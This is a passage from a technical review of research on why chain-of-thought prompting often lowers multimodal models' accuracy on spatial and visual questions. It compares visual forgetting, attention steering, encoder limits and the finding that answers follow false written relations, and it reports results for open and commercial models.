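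The model's judgements of claims about the image are more convincing evidence of forgetting than the attention curves. Before VAPO training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged the claims less accurately the later they were inserted into its reasoning, until its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The image and the type of question stayed the same, and only the amount of preceding text changed. After training, accuracy stayed at around 90%. Part of the decline before training could still be general distraction, since the claims interrupt the model's reasoning. Inserting claims about a passage of text in the same way would show whether the model loses track of images in particular.

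VAPO raised average accuracy on the ten benchmarks to 55.9%, compared with 51.5% for the same training without the perception reward. Its 2.5-point lead over Vision-R1 is a less useful comparison because Vision-R1 had different training data. When Tian and colleagues cut VAPO's rationales short at different points, accuracy rose steadily as they kept more of the rationale, and no longer fell. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, VAPO scored 3.9 points higher than ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning.

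The extra data doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller experiment, adding the claims as ordinary training questions raised accuracy from 49.0% to 49.3%, while using them inside the rationale raised it to 51.0%. Compared with the same training without the perception reward, VAPO gained an average of 5.0 points on the mathematics and logic benchmarks and 3.5 on the general ones. This doesn't quite match Tian and colleagues' description of VAPO as particularly effective on tasks that depend heavily on the image. The larger gain on mathematics and logic fits Jin and colleagues' finding that visual steps limit performance on mathematics problems, and it suggests that VAPO makes models better at reading images in general, not only late in a rationale.

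Tian and colleagues also replaced VAPO's judgements, which test whether the model can still read the image, with a reward for giving the visual tokens a larger share of attention. They kept everything else the same. On six benchmarks, the attention reward barely improved on ordinary training (51.8% against 51.6%), while VAPO reached 56.0%.

### Early answers and steering attention

Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested six open models on charts (ChartQA), computer-generated scenes (CLEVR) and CV-Bench, and compared the two prompts on two of the models. The CoT effects on the three benchmarks, in that order, were −4.2, −0.5 and −3.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and −3.9, −0.3 and −2.0 points for InternVL3.5-4B. The researchers attribute the losses to the models committing to an answer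 too early and making little direct use of the visual tokens while they reason.

To measure early commitment, Sinha and colleagues stopped the model after each token of a rationale, added "Therefore the answer is", and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In smaller models this probability was often high before the reasoning began. They take this as a sign that the model writes the rationale around an answer it has already chosen. That may be true, but a model that gives the correct answer a high probability from the start has solved the problem directly, so this can't be what makes it fail. Early commitment would be harmful if the model settled on a wrong answer, which the measure doesn't capture because it tracks only the correct one.

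Their test of whether the model uses the image is an intervention. They kept the rationale fixed, replaced the image with a blank one, and compared the probability of the correct answer with and without the real image:

$$\text{visual dependence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log p_t - \log p_t^{\text{blank}}\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability after $t$ tokens of the rationale. On ChartQA, the score was 0.97 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.06 for the 3B version. If the logarithms are natural, the real chart made the correct answer about 2.6 times as probable for the larger model and only 6% more probable for the smaller one.

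However, a low score could mean either that the model is ignoring the chart or that the rationale already contains the figures it needs. Once the text includes the right values for 2019 and 2020, a good model could answer the question without the chart.

The smaller models' attention to the image was patchy during the rationale but peaked sharply when they wrote the answer. This also doesn't fit the idea that models simply use the image less and less as they reason.

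Sinha and colleagues' remedy, Attentive-CoT, adds two penalties to supervised fine-tuning on written rationales. One applies when the model gives the answer a high probability in the first half of the rationale, and the other when it attends little to the visual tokens. Accuracy was on average 1.0 points higher on ChartQA, 3.8 on CLEVR and 2.6 on CV-Bench than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same rationales. Much of the CLEVR gain comes from InternVL3.5-4B, which improved by 9 points. InternVL3.5-8B scored 86.7% on CLEVR before fine-tuning and 83.7% after Attentive-CoT, because fine-tuning itself had lowered its accuracy.

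On charts, all six models with Attentive-CoT still scored 0.3 to 3.1 points lower than versions fine-tuned to answer directly. On CLEVR, five of the six scored 0.2 to 1.6 points higher.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that attention alone doesn't show whether a rationale reflects how the model reached its answer, so they also hid the part of the image needed for each question. They used 500 questions that every method had answered correctly. On CLEVR, hiding that part lowered confidence in the correct answer by 28.1 points for the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning and by 59.9 for the one trained with Attentive-CoT. On ChartQA, the drops were 15.6 and 44.2 points. These results are much better evidence than any change in attention that the training made the models rely on the image. Adding only the attention penalty to Qwen2.5-VL-3B moved a lot of attention from the answer to the rationale,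 but visual dependence on CLEVR only rose from 0.41 to 0.43, and accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

*Mitigating Low-Quality Reasoning in MLLMs*, by Tu, Ye and colleagues, also steers attention, but without any training. It uses the model's own attention to find the parts of the image that matter, comparing where the model attends when it sees only the question with where it attends when it also sees the answer options. Dividing one map by the other removes the weight that models tend to put on the edges of an image whatever the question is. At each reasoning step, the method combines the result with the model's current attention, discards isolated points, and increases the weights on the remaining visual tokens. It adds no tokens to the sequence.

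Across eight benchmarks, Qwen2-VL-7B scored over 6 points higher with this method than with ordinary CoT, while using about 60% fewer tokens. But the method also skips the rationale for easy questions. It asks for a one-word answer, measures how uncertain the model is about the first token, and accepts the answer if the uncertainty is below a threshold. On one benchmark, the model answered 97% of questions correctly in the tenth where it was most certain and 24% in the tenth where it was least certain. Skipping unnecessary rationales could account for much of the 6-point gain, since CoT often lowers accuracy on questions a model can already answer. The gain is therefore weak evidence for the value of steering attention.

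### Whether the architecture is to blame

Visual forgetting assumes that the model had access to the relevant detail and then stopped using it. *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* makes the stronger claim that the detail is lost before the reasoning starts. The paper argues that the network connecting the vision encoder to the language model keeps what is easy to describe and merges images that differ only in fine geometry. If two such images produce the same vectors, the language model cannot tell them apart, however long it reasons.

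The logic is sound, but it depends on how often the vectors lose the difference. The paper's mathematical argument assumes that the connecting network compresses geometry this way and doesn't measure how much. The visual tokens can also carry detail that is hard to describe in words, and the language model can attend to them at every step.

The Turing Eye Test consists of 490 images showing text hidden in a pattern of smaller pictures, distorted three-dimensional characters, colour-blindness plates and fused Chinese characters. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored close to zero. Even when a question counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right, no model averaged more than 0.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did no better than the 7B version, and the paper cites this result against the view that larger models will solve the problem.

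The most informative experiment trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the tasks. The table gives first-attempt accuracy in per cent.

| Part trained | Hidden text | 3D characters | Colour-blindness plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Connecting network only | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Everything | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

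This supports half of the claim. Training the language model didn't help, so the failure was in the visual vectors, and better reasoning in text couldn't repair it. But training only the encoder raised accuracy to around 90%. A model that encodes the image once and reasons afterwards can therefore solve these tasks, and the unchanged connecting network can preserve the detail they require. This makes the encoder's training a more likely cause of the failure than the order of perception and reasoning.

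According to the paper, the gains didn't carry over to tasks with a different visual style, so the encoder had probably memorised patterns instead of learning to see better. That is a fair warning about the fix, but narrow training often generalises badly, whatever the architecture.

*Position* also rejects tools as a solution, arguing that they return discrete results and leave the reasoning in text. This is true of a tool that returns a number or a label, but cropping and zooming give the model a new image, and the model chooses the region based on its reasoning so far. That is close to what the paper recommends, which is perception that the reasoning can direct. The paper also found that shrinking the hidden-text images raised accuracy, which suggests that even a very simple tool could help.

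## Whether the answer follows the written text instead of the image

Visual forgetting is gradual, so it should do the most harm in long rationales. Zhang proposes a more abrupt cause that would also apply to short ones. When asked which of two shapes is in front, a model writes a sentence such as "the circle is in front of the square" and then takes its answer from that sentence. The image is still in the sequence, but the model mostly stops using it. CoT therefore helps or hurts depending on whether the sentence is more accurate than the model's direct answer.

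If the answer follows the written text instead of the image, that would explain why CoT lowers accuracy on questions that are easy to put in words. "The circle is in front of the square" contains everything needed to answer the question, but a model that relies on this sentence will answer wrongly if it is false.

Zhang tested the idea on 15 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, though most experiments used seven ordinary models with at most 8 billion. All the questions had two options.

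### Filler text and a second look at the image

Writing any text before the answer might lower accuracy, whatever the text says. To test this, Zhang replaced each rationale with the same number of tokens about the history of paper-making. The 2,850 questions were about photographs from CV-Bench and computer-drawn shapes. The first three columns of the table show the change from direct answering, in points. The last column shows the change from CoT when the model sees the image again after its rationale.

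| Model | CoT | Filler, same message | Filler, message closed | Image shown again after CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −8.8 | −2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −3.9 | −9.3 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | −5.1 | −2.7 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | −9.2 | −5.7 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| Molmo-7B-D | −1.7 | −1.9 | −0.1 | not run |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −3.5 | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +2.5 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
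| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −1.4 | not run | 0.0 | not run |

Putting filler text in the same message as the answer lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy more than real reasoning did. This was a formatting effect, because the filler made the model less likely to choose option A regardless of the question. When the model's message ended after the filler and a new message asked for the final answer, every model scored within 2.3 points of direct answering. Ending the message after a real rationale barely changed the accuracy lost to CoT, so that loss must come from the rationale's content. Phi-3.5-Vision is a partial exception, since filler in a separate message still reproduced a quarter of its CoT loss.

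Showing the image again recovered at most 0.8 points, and repeating the question as well recovered at most 1.5. Molmo-7B-D's image test used a different set of questions, and showing the image again recovered 1.3 of the 12 points lost.

A large part of the CoT loss in this pool comes from Synthetic Depth, a set of 500 drawings of two shapes in which the front shape is always the larger one. Without it, the average loss across the eight models falls from 3.9 points to 2.1, though three models still lose significantly and one gains.

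### The sentence where the answer changes

Zhang's scoring method also makes it possible to watch an answer change partway through a rationale. The forced readout, as this comparison of option letters after "Answer: (" is known, works after any sentence of the rationale as well as at its end. Let $P_j$ be the probability of the correct option after $j$ sentences. For a question that the model gets right directly and wrong with CoT, the commit sentence is

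$$j^* = \min\{\, j : P_i < 0.5 \ \text{for all}\ i \ge j \,\}$$

After this sentence, the model prefers the wrong answer and never changes back. On average, $P_j$ was still about 0.73 two or three sentences earlier. The definition guarantees a drop, so the useful evidence is what the sentence contains.

In the seven ordinary models, 69% to 89% of commit sentences stated a spatial relation, 10 to 32 percentage points more than sentences picked at random from similar positions. Zhang then gave a sample of the commit sentences, with their images, to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to judge. On Synthetic Depth, the two judges agreed that 88.0% of the commit sentences contradicted the image, compared with 9.4% of relation sentences from similar positions in rationales that ended correctly. In a small human check, the paper's author labelled 30 sentences without seeing the judges' labels and agreed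 with them on 23 of the 24 that both could decide.

In 58% of 120 losses by Qwen3-VL-8B, a sentence before the commit sentence had already misdescribed the shapes. These earlier errors lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.4 points on average, compared with 90.6 points for the commit sentences. Most of the earlier errors described an overlap without stating the depth order. Only 11% contained a word like "in front" or "behind", against 71% of the commit sentences. This difference in wording can't be the full explanation, because 37 earlier false sentences did state the depth order and still left the answer unchanged.

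### Three ways to lose a right answer

The 3,014 losses counted at the start of this report come from three sets of drawings of overlapping shapes. The first is the 431 Synthetic Depth drawings in which the overlap is clearly visible. The second is the occlusion twins, where each drawing has a partner in which the two shapes have swapped places, so the correct answer flips, and the front shape is never the larger one. The third, the cue-factorial set, also has twins, and it balances size and height so that only the overlap predicts which shape is in front.

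Two text-only judges found the last relation in each rationale before its conclusion. The shares are percentages of each model's losses.

| Model | Losses | False relation | True relation, wrong answer | No relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 470 | 66 | 7 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 365 | 64 | 22 | 15 |
| InternVL3-8B | 449 | 52 | 23 | 25 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 539 | 38 | 28 | 34 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 541 | 23 | 61 | 16 |
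| Qwen3-VL-8B | 473 | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 177 | 83 | 6 | 11 |
| All seven | 3,014 | 57 | 24 | 20 |

The false relations are mostly misread overlaps, and nearly 70% of the false relations also agree with the question's wording. For one pair of twin drawings, the question was whether a hexagon was on top. Qwen3-VL-8B got both drawings right when it answered directly. With CoT, it wrote that the hexagon was on top in both and answered yes twice. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* similarly attributes the losses it reports to rationales that include visual details because the text makes them likely.

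The rescues mirror the losses, since 75% of the 2,502 answers that CoT corrected came after a true relation.

Accuracy losses after a model writes a true relation are purely verbal failures. They happen mainly when the question states the relation the other way round. For example, a model may write that the circle is in front of the square and then be asked whether the square is behind the circle. The seven models got 29.5% of such questions wrong, compared with 2.4% when the question repeated the relation as written. Molmo-7B-D was an extreme case: when a true relation was placed in its rationale, it answered 99.0% of repeated questions correctly but only 17.1% of reversed ones.

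The 57% average doesn't describe any one model well. When Qwen3-VL-8B fails, it has almost always written something false, whereas Molmo-7B-D has usually written the truth and then drawn the wrong conclusion. The "no relation" group is partly a product of the method, because about half of its rationales stated their only relation in the conclusion, which Zhang had cut off.

### Changing the image under a fixed rationale

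A model that follows its own reasoning isn't doing anything wrong. The question is whether the image still has any influence once the model has written a relation. To find out, Zhang kept the model's rationale, removed the conclusion, and replaced the image with one that has the opposite answer. With $v$ for the original image, $v'$ for the replacement and $c$ for the answer that is correct for $v$,

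$$\text{image effect} = P(\text{answer} = c \mid v) - P(\text{answer} = c \mid v')$$

A model that always answers correctly from the image scores 100 points, and one that ignores the image scores 0.

The clearest results come from 151 CV-Bench photographs paired with questions about left and right. Mirroring the photograph reverses the answer and leaves the scene looking natural. Across the seven models, the image effect averaged 69.6 points with direct answering and 3.4 points with the rationale held fixed. In 125 of these cases, the model had written a false relation about the original photograph, and it never overruled that sentence based on the image.

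Zhang also made 233 pairs of pictures by pasting two photographed objects onto a background and changing which one lay on top. On these pairs, the average image effect fell from 20.5 points to 3.0. On the drawn twins, the image effect with the fixed rationale was between 2.0 and 8.9 points, though some models had a small effect to begin with, such as 3.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B's direct answers.

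For some models, the result depends on how much of the conclusion the experiment removes. Under the strictest rule, the effect on the drawn twins rose from 0.1 to 24.2 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 8.9 to 15.9 for Molmo-7B-D. These effects are still far below the models' scores when answering directly (92.8 and 76.5), but the image evidently has some influence until the model starts to conclude.

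Zhang found the same pattern by blocking parts of the model's attention. Blocking attention to the image changed between 27% and 54% of direct answers, but only between 2% and 9% of answers that followed a rationale. Blocking attention to the last written relation changed between 10% and 24% of the answers that followed a rationale.

### Inserting a true sentence

If the answer follows the text, changing the text should change the answer. Zhang found the first sentence in each rationale that described one shape as being in front of the other, and replaced it with either a true statement or a neutral remark about looking carefully at the shapes. The model then continued from there. The table shows percentage accuracy on the drawn shapes.

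| Model | Direct | CoT | Neutral sentence | True sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.4 | 54.4 | 57.9 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 95.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.6 | 67.0 | 65.0 | 97.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.1 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 100.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 91.2 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.1 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 98.4 |

A true sentence nearly gives the answer away, so a gain is unsurprising. What happens after a false one is more informative. On the cue-factorial set, Qwen3-VL-32B gets 96.4% right when answering directly, and a single false sentence brought it down to 17.6%. (The 8-billion version fell to 7.5%, so the larger model corrects itself somewhat more often.)

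Replacing the false statement with a neutral sentence didn't bring accuracy back to the level of direct answering, and the models usually wrote a new false statement. This rules out the idea that CoT fails because the models occasionally write a false sentence by chance. Molmo-7B-D gained little from the true sentence because that sentence used "in front of", so the model still had to work out the answers to the reversed questions.

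### Whether the model still encodes the right answer

Zhang also checked whether the model's internal vectors contain the correct relation when it writes the wrong one. Zhang trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these vectors as input, to predict the true depth order from the vector at the relation word, such as "front". The probe was trained separately on each group of rationales that made the same statement, so it could not rely on the wording to predict the order. It was right 88% of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B, 91% for Molmo-7B-D and 93% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

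Some of the probe's performance comes from the text. With a plain grey image in place of the drawing, a newly trained probe still reached 75%, 78% and 69%, because the earlier part of the rationale contains clues to whether the statement is false. The image adds 13 to 24 points.

A probe also can't show that the model uses what it encodes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest probe accuracy, but only 53.4% of its direct answers to the same questions were correct. Pushing the internal vectors towards the truth did not improve overall accuracy either. On 300 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 75% and 77% with the intervention and 77% without it. A correct answer given without a rationale is better evidence that a model perceived the image correctly.

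### An equation for the CoT effect

These results lead to a more exact version of the earlier formula, $r\,s + (1-r)\,g - d$. Take only the questions for which the model wrote a relation, and let

- $D$ be the accuracy of direct answering,
- $W$ the share of written relations that are true,
- $a_T$ the share of answers that agree with the relation when it is true,
- $a_F$ the share that agree with it when it is false.

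With two options, an answer is right if it agrees with a true relation or disagrees with a false one:

$$\text{CoT} = a_T W + (1 - a_F)(1 - W)$$

Since $a_T W = W - (1 - a_T)W$, subtracting $D$ gives

$$\text{CoT} - D = x + A, \qquad x = W - D, \qquad A = (1 - a_F)(1 - W) - (1 - a_T)W$$

Here $x$ measures whether the model writes more accurately than it answers, and $A$ measures the step from the written relation to the answer. The earlier formula used $r$ for $W$, $s$ for $a_T$ and $g$ for $1 - a_F$.

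For Molmo-7B-D on the cue-factorial set, $W$ is 93.0% and $D$ is 88.1%, so $x$ is about +5. The model's answer agrees with 79% of the true relations it writes and 71% of the false ones. It loses 0.21 × 93.0, or about 19.5 points, by disagreeing with true relations and gains 0.29 × 7.0, or about 2 points, by disagreeing with false ones. $A$ is therefore about −17, and CoT lowers accuracy by about 12 points on questions where the model wrote a relation. The loss over all questions is 13.1 points because Molmo did even worse when it wrote no relation.

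For InternVL3-8B on Synthetic Depth, $W$ is 63.9% and $D$ is 92.4%, so $x$ is −28.5. The answers agree with 98% of the true relations the model writes and 88% of the false ones, so $A$ is about +3. The model makes its mistakes before the conclusion, and answers that contradict the written relation recover a little accuracy overall.

| Model and drawings | $D$ (%) | $W$ (%) | $x$ | $A$ | CoT effect, all questions |
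|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D, cue-factorial | 88.1 | 93.0 | +5.0 | −17.4 | −13.1 |
| InternVL3-8B, cue-factorial | 64.5 | 76.9 | +12.4 | −6.3 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, cue-factorial | 96.3 | 90.6 | −5.7 | −0.1 | −6.0 |
| InternVL3-8B, Synthetic Depth | 92.4 | 63.9 | −28.5 | +3.1 | −23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Synthetic Depth | 83.0 | 61.5 | −21.5 | +0.7 | −20.2 |

The split between $x$ and $A$ depends on where the rationale is taken to end. If the conclusion counts as part of the writing, only 80.8% of Molmo's relations on the cue-factorial set are true, and $x$ falls from +5.0 to −7.7. The total loss stays the same, but more of it is attributed to the writing.

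On photographs, $A$ is close to zero. Across 13 combinations of model and depth benchmark, $x$ alone came within 1.3 points of the CoT effect on average. In 11 of the 13, the written relation was less accurate than the direct answer. Phi-3.5-Vision lost the most accuracy with CoT, 23 points on CV-Bench, because 53.8% of its written depth relations were correct, compared with 76.4% of its direct answers.

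Zhang calls this a prediction, but measuring $W$ requires running the CoT prompt and judging the rationales, and by then the CoT accuracy is already available. If answers nearly always follow the written relation, CoT accuracy has to be close to $W$, whatever the task. Both sides of the comparison also subtract the same direct accuracy, which alone creates a correlation. When Zhang shuffled the values of $W$ between models on the drawn shapes, the correlation was still 0.72, against 0.93 for the real data. The equation is useful for locating a loss after it has occurred, but users can't use it to decide in advance whether to ask for a rationale.

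### When writing helps

Writing a rationale raises accuracy when the direct answer rests on a bad rule. Objects lower in a photograph are often closer to the camera, and some models apply this rule to everything. On the cue-factorial set, where the rule is right half the time, four of the seven models chose the lower shape as the closer one on 85% to 96% of questions. A rationale reduced this bias in all 13 open models tested. With CoT, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the lower shape 70% of the time, down from 96%.

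The accuracy of those four models rose by only 0.6 to 4.8 points, even though they gave up a useless rule, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached just 56.9%, not much better than guessing. InternVL3.5-38B gained more (+11.6), as did two reasoning models writing their usual rationales, MiMo-VL-7B-RL (+5.7) and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (+8.2). Qwen2.5-VL-32B also relied on the rule, but it lost 5.6 points even though writing a rationale weakened that reliance. The relations it wrote were less accurate than its direct answers, so dropping a bad rule isn't enough unless the model also reads the overlap better when it writes.

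On Synthetic Depth, the size of the shapes almost always gives the right answer, and CoT lowered accuracy by 8.4 to 25.8 points in five of the seven models. Relying less on a shortcut lowers accuracy when the shortcut is reliable. Because size and overlap point to the same answer in these drawings, it is impossible to tell which one the models used when answering directly.

Photographs mix both situations, and the gains and losses from CoT nearly cancel. On the 767 questions from BLINK and 3DSRBench, no model's overall accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount, but accuracy on individual tasks changed much more. Averaged over eight models, CoT lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on BLINK's depth questions and by 4.4 on its spatial relations questions. On 3DSRBench, it raised accuracy by 8.6 points on questions about which object is higher, 5.4 on which is above, and 3.5 on what is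 to an object's left.

The gain on height looks real, because direct accuracy there was close to chance, at 47% to 54%, and a prompt that only made answers more random couldn't have raised accuracy. The gain on "left" is doubtful. Direct accuracy there was 28% to 41%, probably because the models answered from the camera's point of view instead of the object's, and any added randomness would pull a score that low up towards 50%.

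### Fixes that didn't beat direct answering

If a false sentence causes the error, it should be possible to detect that sentence. Zhang tried several methods that need no training and no knowledge of the right answer.

The most elaborate method makes the model give an answer after every sentence of its reasoning. If a sentence makes the model abandon its direct answer, the method rewrites that sentence up to four times and deletes it if every version has the same effect. In the six cases where CoT did significantly worse than direct answering, this recovered 10 to 22 points. But the method never did significantly better than direct answering, lost 59% to 96% of the cases where CoT had corrected a wrong direct answer, and used 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens. This is unsurprising, because removing the sentences that change the direct answer leaves the direct answer with a rationale attached.

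In another method, the models filled in a form with each object's position and which one was in front. On Synthetic Depth, this recovered 13 to 20 points of the loss in five models. On the twins, the models filled in the front object correctly in only 50% to 73% of cases, so the form mostly recorded the same misreadings in a neater format.

On the cue-factorial set, taking the answer from the last relation the model wrote instead of from its conclusion scored 4.0 points above direct answering, as expected if many models fail there at the conclusion. On depth questions about photographs, the same method scored 5.4 points below direct answering because the written relation itself was wrong. Prompts telling the model to inspect the overlap first also scored below direct answering, and one of them lowered Molmo-7B-D's score by 27 points.

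The simplest approach is to use CoT only when the direct answer is uncertain. With a threshold tuned on the main 2,850 questions, four of the seven models gained 1.1 to 2.5 points. On the 767 new questions, changes ranged from −0.8 to +2.1 points and were never statistically significant. The similar rule in Tu and colleagues' method may also depend on a threshold that suits the benchmark.

Asking for a description of the image before the model is given the question lowered scores on the cue-factorial set, by 14.9 points for Molmo-7B-D and 7.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Describing the image first helped MedGemma, which had been guessing without using the image, but Molmo-7B-D was already reading the overlap well.

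### Training a model to look again

Zhang then tried to teach Qwen3-VL-8B to consult the image when it answers. Zhang gave the model its own rationales for newly drawn scenes, with the conclusions removed, and trained it only on the answer letter, which always matched the image shown. One version paired each of 5,040 rationales with its own image, and the text was wrong in 13.3% of those examples. The other version paired each of 2,520 rationales with both its own image and the opposite one, so the text was misleading in half of the examples.

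| | Before training | Own images | Own and opposite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image effect with rationale fixed, pasted objects (points) | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Image effect with rationale fixed, mirrored photographs (points) | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| Direct accuracy, 4,015 natural questions (%) | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Direct accuracy, the 767 new questions (%) | 70.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| CoT effect, main 2,850 questions (points) | −3.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

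Just one pass of training on a small set of drawings changed how the model treats photographs. This suggests that open models ignore the image because of a learned tendency that more training can correct. Some of the strongest closed models already follow the image when it is swapped. Training on opposite images added little and made the model rely less on its text. When the image was plain grey, the version trained on its own images followed the relation written in the rationale on 84% of the pasted-object questions, compared with 66% for the version trained on opposite images.

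In the last row of the table, the CoT loss disappeared but no gain replaced it, so the rationale now makes hardly any difference to accuracy. That is good for questions about which shape is in front, but relying so little on the rationale could do harm on a geometry problem, where the model needs to use the equation it has just written. The pilot tested only spatial questions and a single model. The training also included left-right questions in CV-Bench's format, so only the images in the mirrored-photograph test were new to the model.

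### How far the explanation reaches

This explanation fits two-option questions about one relation unusually well, because a single sentence determines the answer. A rationale for a counting question contains many facts, and getting one wrong may not change the answer. With five bird species to choose from, an answer that contradicts a false statement can still be wrong, so the equation for $A$ no longer holds. The largest losses also come from drawings, and the evidence on false relations depends almost entirely on AI judges.

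The equation covers only the difference between the two prompts, and models fail at many spatial questions under both. On *CausalSpatial* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning about objects in space, models did not consistently improve when they gave the answer before the rationale. The paper's explanation is that the models had already misread the scene and then wrote a fluent justification. For such questions, removing the rationale does not correct the misreading.

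The rationales were limited to 512 tokens, and the seven ordinary models averaged between 51 and 218. The filler test makes length alone an unlikely cause of losses in short answers, which is another reason to doubt that it explains the losses Zhu and colleagues found. Reasoning models that write thousands of tokens and go back over their own work may behave differently, and the test can't rule out that length itself harms them.

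The conflict with visual forgetting is smaller than it seems. Tian and colleagues' rationales were not much longer than Qwen3-VL-8B's, and showing the image again helped little in either case. The two accounts differ in why the image loses its influence, but Zhang's measurements of correct rationales suggest how one could be mistaken for the other. Before Qwen3-VL-8B wrote its first true relation, swapping the image moved the answer by 47.1 points. The effect fell to 26.9 points right after that sentence and to 7.8 two sentences later. Plotted against rationale length, this drop would look like forgetting, although it began when the model stated the relation.

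At least some models can still use the image after writing a rationale. Zhang added either a correct or a wrong conclusion to InternVL3-8B's rationales about left and right. The model's acceptance rate was 86.7 points higher for correct conclusions than for wrong ones with the image, and 36.9 points higher without it. The model could therefore still check a statement against the image when the statement conflicted with the rest of the text. However, Tian and colleagues' test with inserted claims suggests that models lose some access to the image in longer rationales. Repeating that test with neutral filler in place of the reasoning would separate the effect of length from the answer's tendency to follow the text, because filler adds length without stating any relation to follow.

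## Whether the strongest models still show the split

Zhang's fine-tuning experiment suggests that a model can learn to recheck the image before answering, and the companies with the most capable models may already train theirs to do so. Nearly all the losses described so far come from open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. There is less evidence on the leading commercial models of 2026, and it is harder to interpret because most of these models reason before they reply even when the prompt asks for the answer alone.

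### Direct answers that contain hidden reasoning

Many commercial models write reasoning that the user never sees. The provider's API (the interface through which programs send questions to a model) usually reports the number of hidden tokens but not their text. Zhang tested six models through such APIs: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4. Although the direct prompt ended with "Answer with the option's letter only," the models wrote hidden reasoning on 52% to 100% of these questions with the reasoning setting on high, depending on the model and the question set.

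With $h$ and $h'$ for the hidden reasoning, the two conditions become:

- direct answering: $(h, a) = M(I, p_d, q)$
- CoT prompting: $(h', r, a) = M(I, p_c, q)$

The difference in accuracy now measures what a visible rationale $r$ adds to a hidden one. If reasoning in words made a model worse at reading the picture, it would lower accuracy in both conditions, and the measured effect could still be zero.

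Lowering the reasoning setting only partly prevents hidden reasoning. At their lowest settings, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote no hidden reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra reasoned on 0.3% of easy drawings and 29% of hard ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 23% of easy drawings and 90% of hard ones. Hidden reasoning is most common on the questions where a loss would be easiest to detect. Gemini 4 Argon's API rejected the lower setting, and HY4's documentation doesn't list one.

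### Overlapping shapes and ordinary spatial questions

On the 800 standard questions about overlapping shapes, five of the six models scored between 99.1% and 100% when answering directly. Their few misses were replies that failed or that Zhang's software couldn't read. With CoT, all five scored 100%, and the sixth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rose from 90.1% to 90.9%. On the same drawings, the open Qwen3-VL-32B lost 6.8 points with CoT.

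Scores this high hide any gain and can hide part of a loss, because a model could get worse at reading overlaps and still read the easy ones. Zhang therefore made a harder set of 576 questions, with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur, noise, smaller objects and distracting shapes. The open models Zhang tested on it scored close to chance.

For the hard set, Zhang reports sensitivity, which measures how well a model separates true statements from false ones after allowing for any habit of saying yes:

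$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of true statements the model accepts, $F$ is the share of false statements it accepts, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, and an unbiased model with a $d'$ of 2 is about 84% accurate. The last column gives the effect of CoT on accuracy, measured against direct answering at the high reasoning setting.

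| Model | $d'$, direct, lowest reasoning | $d'$, direct, high reasoning | $d'$, CoT | CoT effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | not available | 3.66 | 3.70 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.77 | 2.72 | 2.98 | +1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.04 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.60 | +1.4 |
| HY4 | not available | 0.99 | 1.08 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.48 | −1.6 |

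CoT didn't significantly lower any model's sensitivity, and it raised GPT-6 Astra's by 0.26, correcting 14 wrong answers and turning 3 right answers wrong. One significant gain among six models is weak evidence that CoT helps, but there is no sign of the declines that open models showed.

Comparing the two direct columns shows the effect of hidden reasoning in the two models that can switch it off completely. Hidden reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Max's sensitivity by 0.26 and raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 0.18. Both changes are barely significant, so they don't settle whether reasoning itself harms perception in these models.

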